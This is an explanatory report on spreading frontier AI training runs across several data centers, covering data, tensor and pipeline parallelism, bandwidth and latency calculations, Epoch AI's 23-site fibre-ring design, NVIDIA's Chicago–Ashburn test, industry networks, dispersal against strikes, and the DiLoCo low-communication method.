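# Spreading frontier AI training across several data centers

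## Why large training runs are concentrated, and what dispersing one means

A large language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation, often months long, that sets those numbers. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, have usually kept each run inside one data center, where very fast cables connect tens of thousands of chips (GPUs or Google's equivalent, TPUs). In multi-site training, one owner coordinates a single run across several distant data centers. Google and OpenAI have both done some multi-site training, and Microsoft has built a network for it between Wisconsin and Georgia.

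Electricity is the usual reason for spreading a training run across several data centers. Spreading it also matters to anyone worried about war or sabotage, because an enemy could stop a run in one place by destroying that place. Here, a site is a campus that a single local event, such as a military strike or a power failure, could put out of action. A single-site target is a site whose loss would by itself stop a project's frontier training.

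### One training step

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's 405-billion-parameter model in fairly full detail, which makes it a convenient example. Each training step begins with a batch of text, about 16 million tokens in Llama 3's case (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a formula turns the errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The resulting list of 405 billion numbers is the gradient. In the update, the software shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and then the next step begins. Meta planned its training schedule over 1.2 million steps.

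The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced, so any speedup has to come from within a step. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, one Llama 3 step takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single GPU couldn't hold the model in memory. Even if it could, at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from each GPU, it would need about 27 hours for that step and more than 3,000 years for the whole run. Meta used 16,384 GPUs, so by the same arithmetic a step took about six seconds.

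Training on ten thousand chips is, in the abstract, the same computation as training on one, according to *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Each group of chips processes only its own share of the batch, so its gradient reflects only that share. If every group updated its weights from its own gradient alone, the run would produce many slightly different models, which would drift further apart with each step. To train a single model, the groups add their gradients together and all apply the same update before any of them goes on. This method, called synchronous training, makes the whole run as slow as its slowest part. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains that one bottleneck leaves the rest of the GPUs idle. Meta's engineers warn that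 a single GPU failure may even force a restart of the entire job.

Developers put the chips for a large training run close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of up to 72 chips with 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth between them, and links of 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second between chips across the site. Microsoft's engineers stacked the racks on two floors to shorten the cables.

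### Dividing the work

Engineers split a step among chips in three main ways, and the amount of traffic differs enormously between them.

Data parallelism splits each batch among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and exchanges only its gradient with the other groups at each step. The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights.

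Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips, so no chip can compute a whole layer alone. The chips have to exchange intermediate results, called activations, before and after each block of the network, in both the forward and backward passes, and computation stops until those results arrive. Meta limited tensor parallelism to groups of eight GPUs, the number in one server.

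Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into consecutive stages. Each stage sends its activations to the next and later receives gradients back, so traffic occurs only at the boundaries between stages. However, the first stage is idle while the last one works. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles and shorten them by splitting the batch into small pieces called microbatches.

Meta combined all three forms of parallelism. It split each layer across eight GPUs and the model into sixteen stages, so one copy took 128 GPUs, and it ran 128 copies. It used data parallelism over the longest network paths because that form tolerates delay best.

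### Bandwidth, latency and the all-reduce

An operation called an all-reduce combines the gradients. Each participant starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. The operation's speed depends on the link's bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and latency (how long a signal takes to arrive).

Suppose Meta had split Llama 3's training between two sites 1,000 km apart, with 64 copies of the model at each. Each site first adds up its own gradients, so it only has to send one total to the other site. Meta summed gradients at four bytes per number, which makes each total about 1.6 terabytes, or 13 trillion bits. The sites send their totals simultaneously. Over a business internet line of 10 gigabits per second, the exchange takes about 22 minutes, while the computation for each training step takes six seconds. At 10 terabits per second the exchange takes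 1.3 seconds, and at 100 terabits per second it takes 0.13 seconds.

Latency matters little for data parallelism, which incurs the delay between sites only once or twice per step. A signal in optical fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, the figure Epoch AI uses in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds 5 milliseconds each way. An owner can add bandwidth by laying more fiber but can do very little to shorten this delay. Tensor parallelism would incur it at least four times per layer. For a model with a hundred layers, that adds at least two seconds of waiting to a single pass through the model, and one step may contain many passes.

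With more than two sites, the usual method passes partial sums around a ring. Each link carries roughly one gradient's worth of data in each direction no matter how many sites join, though the path around the ring gets longer. As How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains, the sites can start exchanging one layer's gradient while the chips are still working backward through the other layers, so part of the transfer can overlap with computation.

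### Why data parallelism is the one to stretch

The obvious alternative is pipeline parallelism. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is generally the better choice between data centers because activations are smaller than gradients. The paper puts gradients at about 24 times the size of activations for Llama 3 405B and 182 times for DeepSeek-V3. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) also favors pipelines, citing an earlier experiment in which they trained faster across regions.

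Those ratios somewhat overstate the pipeline's advantage, because they count one text sequence per copy of the model, and each of Llama 3's copies processed sixteen in a step. With sixteen million tokens at 16,384 numbers each, about 270 billion numbers cross the boundary in each direction, against 405 billion for the gradient, so the ratio over a whole step is closer to 1.5 to 1. Delay also hurts a pipeline more. Chen and colleagues show that in a standard schedule the work forms a chain that crosses the long link repeatedly, and the number of crossings grows with the number of microbatches. Their reordered schedules cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with traditional ones, which gives some idea of how much time a naive pipeline can lose.

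For a reader worried about attack there is a more basic objection. If a pipeline runs through three sites, each holds a third of the layers and none holds a working model, so the loss of any one stops the run. The owner has replaced one single-site target with three. Under data parallelism every site holds a complete copy, and the survivors have what they need to continue. (The pipeline does have one merit in security: a thief who gets into one site finds only part of the weights there.)

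In practice, developers have mostly used data parallelism to split training between sites. Epoch AI reports that Google did this across several nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and that NVIDIA tested a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Within each site, engineers still use tensor and pipeline parallelism.

### One owner or many

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" almost interchangeably, which causes confusion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction. In distributed training, which the paper also calls "multi-data centre training", a central entity coordinates physically distant pools of chips. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and no central entity coordinates them. The example given is INTELLECT-1,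 a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet.

The first kind is better called "multi-site" training, since every frontier run is distributed over many chips, even when they are all in one data hall. The second kind is better defined by ownership than by the absence of a coordinator, because Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no project had yet become fully decentralized. Decentralized training runs on machines that belong to many different owners, usually over the public internet. By this definition, the plan in Epoch AI's article for 23 data centers on a private fiber network is multi-site training, despite the word "decentralized" in the article's title.

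A single owner can lay fiber, buy identical chips and post guards, while a volunteer network can do none of these things. The difference is clearest in bandwidth. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits a second. Sending one Llama 3 gradient at that speed would take two and a half days.

Decentralized projects therefore exchange data far less often. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange that takes 60. With an exchange after every batch, the chips do useful work 6.25% of the time, but with one after every 500 batches, this rises to more than 97%. Letting copies of the model train alone for that long is called low-communication training, and DiLoCo is the best-known method. Owners of multi-site runs can also use it to spend less on fiber.

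### Three distances

"Several data centers" can mean neighboring buildings or sites at opposite ends of a country. The communication delay is several hundred times longer across a country than between neighboring buildings, and the degree of protection that dispersal provides also differs.

| Distance | One-way delay | Example | Dispersal against an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | Up to 0.01 ms | Several buildings sharing one power supply | No, this is one site |
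| About 100 km | 0.5 ms | Google's data centers in Iowa and Nebraska | Yes against a single strike, weakly against a campaign |
| Across a continent | About 6 ms from Wisconsin to Atlanta | Microsoft's Fairwater sites | Yes against a single strike; against a campaign it depends on the attacker's reach |

The campus delay comes from Chen and colleagues, and the Google example from conference slides by Kryś and colleagues. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* gives the distance between Wisconsin and Atlanta as roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). These delays assume dedicated fiber. Chen and colleagues measured delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds and bandwidth of at most 5 gigabits a second between rented machines in different cloud regions, so distance alone doesn't determine whether two sites can train together.

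Even many buildings on one campus don't count as dispersed if one substation feeds them all or one salvo can hit them all. A single fire or missile can't take out two sites 100 km apart, though they may still share a power grid or a cable route. Sites on opposite sides of a continent probably share neither.

Even then, sites that are far apart can all be within an enemy's reach. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian company Yandex within about a week. Two of them, at Sasovo and Kaluga, are more than 300 km apart. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, notes that the three held all of Yandex's operating supercomputers. Yandex hasn't disclosed whether the supercomputers were damaged, so outsiders can't yet tell how much training capacity it lost.

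Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only at two of these facilities. But Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. Those customers were running cloud services, which are much easier to move between regions than a synchronous training run.

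### Power and attack

Owners may disperse a training run because power is scarce or because they fear an attack, and the two motives lead to different designs. So far, scarce power has been the main motive. Epoch AI cites projections of training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can deliver, and notes that requests to connect even 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for building so far from Wisconsin. An owner short of power will want every site working on the run all the time, while an owner who expects an attack wants the run to survive the loss of a site, which requires either spare capacity or accepting slower training.

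"Attack" can also mean a strike, sabotage or espionage. A strike is an open physical attack, such as by drone or missile, that destroys or disables a site. Sabotage is covert interference by an insider or intruder that damages the equipment or corrupts the run. Espionage is the theft of weights, code or methods, and it can leave the run untouched. Dispersal plausibly helps against strikes, but it may well make sabotage and espionage easier, since each new site adds staff, cables and, under data parallelism, another full copy of the weights.

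Judging a dispersal plan therefore requires knowing both its overhead and what it protects. The overhead includes time spent waiting, extra computation to reach the same model quality, and money. Epoch AI calculates that its 23-site run would take at most 5% longer than a centralized one, while Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* infers from the industry's demand for giant campuses that the loss of efficiency must be substantial. The protection depends on which sites an enemy would still have to hit to stop the run, and what a thief could steal from any one of them.

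## Linking sites by fibre and training in step

Epoch AI got its 5% figure by designing a specific training run in 2025, which would draw 10 gigawatts and synchronize 23 data centers at every step. Each number in the design depends on the ones before it, so a planner can change one assumption and see what else has to change.

### From gigawatts to seconds per step

To site the data centers in its design, Epoch AI searched the eastern United States for gas-fired power plants that run well below capacity. It chose 23 with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare and imagined a data center beside each. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect them. Epoch doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, and uses them only to show that the grid has this much spare capacity.

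Some of the 23 locations are too close together to count as separate sites. According to the coordinates in the design's appendix, two of the plants are about 300 meters apart in Georgia, and two more are about a kilometer apart in New Jersey, so one local event could plausibly disable either pair. The spare capacity also adds up to almost exactly 10 gigawatts, so the design has no reserve if a site is lost.

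Ten gigawatts can run about 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, which hold 3.7 million GPUs. If the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, they can perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. That is a hundred times the computation used in xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of at the time.

The design trains a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case 4 trillion. The computation depends on these active weights (six operations × 4 trillion weights × 2,000 trillion tokens gives the 5 × 10²⁸). But a whole batch uses all the weights, so the gradient has 72 trillion numbers. A model with 4 trillion weights that used all of them for every token would need the same computation but an eighteenth of the network traffic.

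Epoch AI also assumes that the entire budget goes to pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. In practice, much of it would go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are both easier to split between sites than pretraining is.

The next choice, the batch size, determines how often the sites have to exchange gradients. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, because the quirks of individual texts average out. Beyond a certain point the gradient is accurate enough already, and adding more text to the batch barely reduces the number of steps. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. The usual formula, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, is:

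(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

A run needs S steps and E tokens to reach a given quality. It would need the fewest steps, S_min, with enormous batches and the fewest tokens, E_min, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min, and a run at that size needs twice S_min steps and twice E_min tokens.

Epoch AI based its estimate on a 2025 finding by Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Extrapolating to 2,000 trillion training tokens gives a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 70 times Llama 3's.

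Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million updates. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each update can take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch rounds this to five seconds and allows 5% of it, or 250 milliseconds, for the sites to synchronize.

### Fitting the exchange into 250 milliseconds

Signal delay takes up only a tenth of that allowance. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. The switches add 28 microseconds at each data center, or less than a millisecond around the ring. Epoch AI also expects corrupted data to cause about one retransmission per exchange, adding roughly another millisecond.

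Transmitting the gradient takes up most of the allowance. At 16 bits per number, 72 trillion numbers come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). Each link in the ring carries about that much in each direction. With links of 6 petabits per second, the transmission takes about 190 milliseconds, and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

A link of six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the chips could keep it full. The smallest data center in the design has about 1,530 racks, each with network ports for 28.8 terabits per second, which makes 44 petabits per second in total. Its two links to neighboring sites need 12 petabits per second.

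The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the chips do nothing during the exchange. In practice, part of the transfer can overlap with computation. Without that overlap, the links are busy for 0.2 seconds and idle for the remaining 4.6 seconds of the step. The same traffic would need less than a quarter of a petabit per second if it were spread evenly over the whole step. No real run could achieve that, because the sites can't start sending until the last part of the batch reaches its backward pass, but even partial overlap would allow links with less capacity.

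Epoch AI's assumption of 16 bits per number is more optimistic, since Meta summed Llama 3's gradients at 32 bits. At 32 bits, the exchange would take about 0.4 seconds, or 8% of a step, unless the owner doubled the bandwidth.

The bandwidth also depends on how the planner divides the computation between weights and text. The design uses 500 tokens per active weight because developers now train models on far more text than the older rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight. With the same computation and the same ratio of active to total weights, the old rule gives a model with about 360 trillion weights, trained on about 400 trillion tokens. Steps would last over 10 seconds, but the gradient would be five times larger, and each link would need about 11 petabits per second.

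### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million. Burying fiber along highways costs about $53,000 per kilometer, mostly for digging, and the 120 fiber pairs add $6,700 per kilometer. Over 4,800 km, that comes to $290 million. Each data center also needs about 240 switches at roughly $20,000 each, or $120 million across all sites. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2%.

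That total leaves out the transceivers that turn data into light of a particular wavelength, because Epoch doesn't include them in its list of costs. According to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a long fiber link needs a transceiver at both ends of each channel, as well as an amplifier every 60 to 100 km. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link in this design needs 7,500 channels, so the whole ring needs about 345,000 transceivers. If each one cost $10,000, which is only an assumption, they would add about $3.5 billion, and the network would still cost less than 2% as much as the buildings and racks.

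The switches may also cost more than Epoch AI estimates, because its estimate uses the price of the Tomahawk 5, a switch designed mainly for inside data centers. When a switch at the far end of a link fills up, it signals the sender to stop, but data already on the way keeps arriving. On a 200 km link at 800 gigabits per second, about 200 megabytes can arrive on a single port before the flow stops. Meta uses switches with unusually large memories on its long links for this reason (*Building Prometheus*, 2026).

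Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would still be a small part of the project's budget. Construction time is a bigger constraint. Epoch AI warns that permits for building across state lines would be complicated. Patel and colleagues point out that laying fiber takes time, although many American roads, railways and power lines already have unused fiber alongside them. Microsoft built its network from new cables and ones it had acquired years before.

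### If the batch has to be smaller

The design depends most on its batch size, which nobody has tested at anything like this scale. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in December 2024, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. The following calculation is not Epoch AI's, but it changes only the design's batch size. With 63 million tokens per batch, the run needs about 32 million updates, and each can take only 0.27 seconds. Five percent of that is 14 milliseconds, but the signal delay alone is 24 milliseconds, which more bandwidth cannot reduce.

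The table repeats the calculation for batches in between. Each row keeps the 100-day schedule, the 4,800 km ring and the 72-trillion-weight model.

| Batch (tokens) | Time per step | 5% allowance | Left after signal delay | Bandwidth each link needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 238 ms | 214 ms | 5.2 petabits/s |
| 500 million | 2.2 s | 108 ms | 84 ms | 13 petabits/s |
| 250 million | 1.1 s | 54 ms | 30 ms | 37 petabits/s |
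| 111 million | 0.48 s | 24 ms | Nothing | No bandwidth is enough |
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 14 ms | Less than nothing | No bandwidth is enough |

The design already fails at 250 million tokens, because its two links of 37 petabits per second would need more bandwidth than all the network ports at the smallest data center provide. At 63 million tokens, with the 6-petabit links as planned, waiting would add 0.22 seconds to every 0.27-second step, and the 100-day run would take about 180 days.

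Using DeepSeek's batch unchanged is a harsh test, however, because a run with far more data can use a far larger batch if the critical batch size grows with the square root of the training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and scaling its batch up to a run of 2,000 trillion gives about 730 million tokens. Each link would then need about 8 petabits per second, which is still within reach. The same calculation from Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens gives only about 180 million, and each link would need over 70 petabits per second. Neither company necessarily chose the largest workable batch, so these figures don't refute the estimate of 1.1 billion, but they suggest that a planner should test large batches on smaller models before digging trenches for the fibre.

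Large batches can also require extra tokens, which Epoch AI's 5% doesn't include because it compares a dispersed run with a centralized one that uses the same batch size. By the formula above, a run needs E_min × (1 + batch size / critical batch size) tokens. If 1.1 billion is the critical size in that formula, a run with a batch half that size would need a quarter fewer tokens than one at the full size to reach the same quality. If a single campus could use a smaller batch, some of the extra tokens would be due to dispersal.

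But a single campus with 3.7 million GPUs couldn't easily use small batches either. A batch of 63 million tokens would give each GPU an average of 17 tokens per step, compared with about 1,000 for Llama 3 and about 300 in Epoch's design. The machines on the campus would also have to exchange data at every step, and a 0.27-second step would leave very little time for that. Much of the pressure toward large batches therefore comes from the number of chips, and would exist even if they were all in one place.

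Patel and colleagues expected signal delay, more than bandwidth, to be the lasting limit on training across regions. They calculated a round trip of about 43 milliseconds between the American coasts and thought standard synchronous training would struggle with it. Whether they are right depends on the length of a training step, since 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 4.8-second step but 16% of a 0.27-second step.

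### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

NVIDIA has tested synchronous training over a distance comparable to the one between Microsoft's two Fairwater locations. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, first on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site setup ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. The share of the GPUs' theoretical capacity that went into useful arithmetic fell from 51% to 49%.

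The software synchronizes the sites in three stages. First, each site adds up its own gradients and gives each of its GPUs one slice of the total. The GPUs that hold matching slices in Chicago and Ashburn then exchange and add them. Finally, each site distributes the finished slices to all its GPUs. The software sends the long-distance traffic in chunks while the GPUs are still computing, which keeps much of the transfer time from slowing the training.

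Each site also keeps a full copy of the optimizer state, the running averages that the software uses to calculate each update. NVIDIA does this to reduce traffic, but a site would also need that state to continue the run if another site failed.

Synchronous training performs the same calculation wherever the machines are, apart from rounding. A planner therefore needs little beyond the speed result, and doesn't need a second experiment to check whether training across two sites would produce a worse model.

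The test is less informative about very large clusters. Epoch's design has about 1,200 times as many GPUs as NVIDIA used, and a small cluster takes a long time to complete each training step of a large model. With Llama 3's batch size and Meta's speed per GPU, one step on NVIDIA's cluster would last more than 20 seconds, leaving plenty of time to exchange data between sites while computation continues. NVIDIA did not publish the batch size or the link's bandwidth. It reported the figures itself, and it sells the chips and networking equipment.

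The measured round-trip delay between the two sites was 21 milliseconds, about twice what 1,000 km of straight fiber would require. Cables rarely follow the shortest line, and equipment along the route adds a little delay. If the delay around Epoch AI's ring grew in the same proportion, it would reach about 50 milliseconds. The design would still work with 1.1-billion-token batches if the owner added some bandwidth, but the smallest batch that could meet the 5% limit would rise from 111 million tokens to about 230 million.

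### Frontier runs at more than one data center

Neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed the distance or the bandwidth between the parts of the runs that it divided.

Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously across several data centers, according to its technical report on the first Gemini models. It used data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips and kept the other forms of parallelism inside each group. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said the training took place at multiple sites with multiple clusters in each. Patel and colleagues say Google has software for splitting a synchronous run among campuses in the same region. They place three of its campuses around Council Bluffs and Omaha about 15 miles (24 km) from one another, with a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. Patel and colleagues don't show which of these campuses, if any, trained Gemini.

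Gemini 2.5's training may not have been dispersed in any way that matters for an attack. Epoch AI estimates from the model's probable training computation that Google used between 2 and 20 pods of 8,960 chips each, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts in total. It suspects that the pods were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio.

The same doubt applies to GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in an OpenAI discussion, excerpted and annotated in *GPT-4.5*, that the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to move to multicluster training. But a cluster is a group of connected machines, and two clusters can share a campus. A paper on power management by researchers at OpenAI and other companies mentions training jobs that span several data centers on the same electricity grid,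 which fits short distances better than long ones.

Microsoft has disclosed more about its network than about what runs on it. Its AI WAN (wide-area network) connects its two Fairwater locations, in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Microsoft has installed 120,000 miles of fiber for it and hopes to train models with hundreds of trillions of weights. The company's technical account doesn't give the bandwidth between the two locations. At a conference in May 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, put the AI WAN's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second. Converge Digest's *HOTI25 Microsoft maps out 100B AI networking fabric* gives more than 2 petabits per second for Microsoft's entire long-distance network, which also carries ordinary cloud traffic.

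Nearby buildings get a faster connection. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Guthrie said on a tour with Dwarkesh Patel that a "one petabit network" would join the Atlanta data center to another under construction close by, while the AI WAN would connect both to Wisconsin. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the goal was to combine the sites for one large training job, and that Microsoft would also use them to generate data and run finished models.

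The dates suggest that any training job across the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites is recent. GeekWire reported Microsoft's November 2025 announcement that it had linked the two, but WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) dates the completion of the first Wisconsin data center to June 2026. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*, also describes the Wisconsin facility as running and connected to the one in Georgia. Microsoft hasn't named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both. When Microsoft opened the Atlanta site, the company's Mark Russinovich said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

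### Faster links in 2026

The 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's design no longer looks unusually large. Meta is building a network for Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster in Ohio, and gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between a pair of regions in that network. In 2024, Patel and colleagues assumed that companies could soon reach about 5 petabits per second between campuses in one region and 1 between regions.

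Meta doesn't give the distance these links cover, and it is hard to guess. It describes Prometheus as several buildings in "a single larger region", which could mean one site or several. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports a plan to spread AI clusters over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. Even at these speeds, the connections between buildings have less capacity than the networks inside them. The machines in a building can typically produce about 4.5 times as much traffic as its connection to the wider network can carry. This limit needn't slow data parallelism much, because each building can add up its own gradients before sending anything.

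Google's Virgo network has a similar headline number, but it mostly connects chips within a data center. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) say in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that it can link 134,000 chips with up to 47 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth. That is the total capacity between one half of the chips and the other, not the capacity of a cable between distant sites. Google uses an older network, Jupiter, for very large runs across several sites, but Siman-Tov and Singh don't give its bandwidth.

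Koley and Singh (2026), who work at Google, write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can extend across several data centers and that, with Google's software, a single logical cluster can grow to a million chips with almost no loss of efficiency per chip. They don't name a run of that size or say how far apart the chips would be. Until Google publishes a measurement, the million-chip figure is a vendor's description of what the system can do.

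Smaller companies can now buy links of this kind. DriveNets (2026), which sells networking software and equipment, announced in July that it had joined two data centers belonging to the cloud company WhiteFiber. They are 52 miles (84 km) apart, and DriveNets claims 111.2 terabits per second of bandwidth and a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. The delay is plausible, since light needs about 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back in fiber. The companies tested the link by comparing traffic between two racks at the same site with traffic between two racks at different sites. This test is little help in predicting how thousands of GPUs would perform in a months-long run. DriveNets also calls the project the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, which seems inconsistent with what Google and Microsoft had already built unless the definition is very narrow.

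The table shows how long each link would take to send the gradient of a model with 2 trillion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 16 bits per number. Each time is the gradient's size divided by the link's bandwidth, which leaves out signal delay and assumes the training run has the whole link to itself.

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth | Time to send the gradient | Known training run? |
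|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test, Chicago to Ashburn | About 1,000 km | Not disclosed | Unknown | Yes, as a test |
| Google's data centers for Gemini Ultra | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI's clusters for GPT-4.5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Yes |
| Microsoft's AI WAN, Atlanta to Wisconsin | About 1,100 km | Up to 400 terabits/s for the whole AI WAN (company claim) | 80 ms at best | None named |
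| Microsoft's neighboring data centers in Atlanta | Not disclosed ("nearby") | 1 petabit/s (company claim) | 32 ms | None named |
| Meta's pairs of regions | Not disclosed | 16–48 petabits/s (company claim) | 1–2 ms | None named |
| Google's Virgo | Within a campus, extendable to other data centers | 47 petabits/s across the network (company claim) | Not comparable | None named |
| WhiteFiber's two data centers | 84 km | 111.2 terabits/s (vendor claim) | 290 ms | None named |

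If the claimed bandwidths are accurate, synchronous training of a model this size needs far less than 6 petabits per second. Even WhiteFiber's link, the slowest with a published figure, would add only about 5% to a six-second step like Llama 3's. The gradient for a model with 72 trillion weights would take over ten seconds to send on the same link, and almost three on Microsoft's AI WAN.

Real traffic will be less orderly than these divisions imply. Thousands of machines send gradients in bursts at the same time, and a burst that overfills a switch causes delays or lost data. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports a warning from Ohio State University researchers that congestion, packet loss and synchronization can all reduce the performance of linked clusters, however fast the cables are. An owner can measure these losses before committing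 to a frontier run by repeating NVIDIA's comparison on its own link with the planned batch size and step time.

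## Synchronizing less often: DiLoCo and its variants

Sites that train in step need very fast links because they exchange a full gradient every few seconds. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", cuts this traffic by letting each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their copies. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model while their owners' data stays on the phones.

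A learner is a group of chips that trains a full copy of the model. A multi-site run would naturally have one learner per site. The chips within a learner still synchronize at every step over the site's own network, so only the traffic between sites changes.

### One outer step

DiLoCo has two nested loops. Inner steps are ordinary training updates within one learner. After H inner steps, an outer step merges the learners. With M learners, one round works like this:

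1. Every learner starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each learner runs H inner steps on its own share of the text and ends with its own weights, θᵢ. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which sets the size of each weight's change from running averages of recent gradients.
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives its outer gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
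4. The learners exchange their outer gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. Every learner applies the same update to the old weights, using a rule called Nesterov momentum:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here m is a running total of past outer gradients, and the momentum β determines how quickly old ones fade. The outer learning rate α scales the update. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

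Suppose two learners train a model with only one weight, which starts at 1.00. After H inner steps, the weight is 0.90 in one learner and 0.96 in the other. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. Since m starts at zero, it becomes 0.07. The new weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.907, and both learners start the next round from there. Averaging the two copies would have given 0.93, so momentum has moved the weight further in the direction both learners were moving.

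If the average outer gradient is 0.07 again in the next round, m grows to 0.133 and the weight moves by 0.133, up from 0.093. If the gradient stayed at 0.07 indefinitely, the weight's movement per round would level off at 0.49, seven times the average change (α / (1 − β) = 7). Momentum therefore amplifies changes that persist from round to round. But if one learner had moved the weight to 0.90 and the other to 1.10, their outer gradients would have canceled, and the H steps each learner took would have contributed nothing to the weight's average change.

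DiLoCo takes more memory than an ordinary run, which stores only the weights and AdamW's two running averages. DiLoCo also stores the old weights and m, so it keeps five numbers per weight instead of three. It uses the extra two only during an outer step, so they can be kept in cheaper memory the rest of the time.

### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested models with 60, 150 and 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time. For the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-weight model normally for 24,000 steps, then switched to eight learners for another 64,000. With H = 500, the second phase had 128 outer steps, and the learners communicated 500 times less often than in synchronous training.

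The results are in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.

| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, with a batch eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight learners | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One learner, with eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

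DiLoCo outperformed synchronous training that used the same amount of computation and time. The comparison may slightly favor DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned its outer settings but left the rest of the recipe unchanged, even though a larger batch often works best with a different learning rate. The last row also shows that DiLoCo could have gotten more from the same computation.

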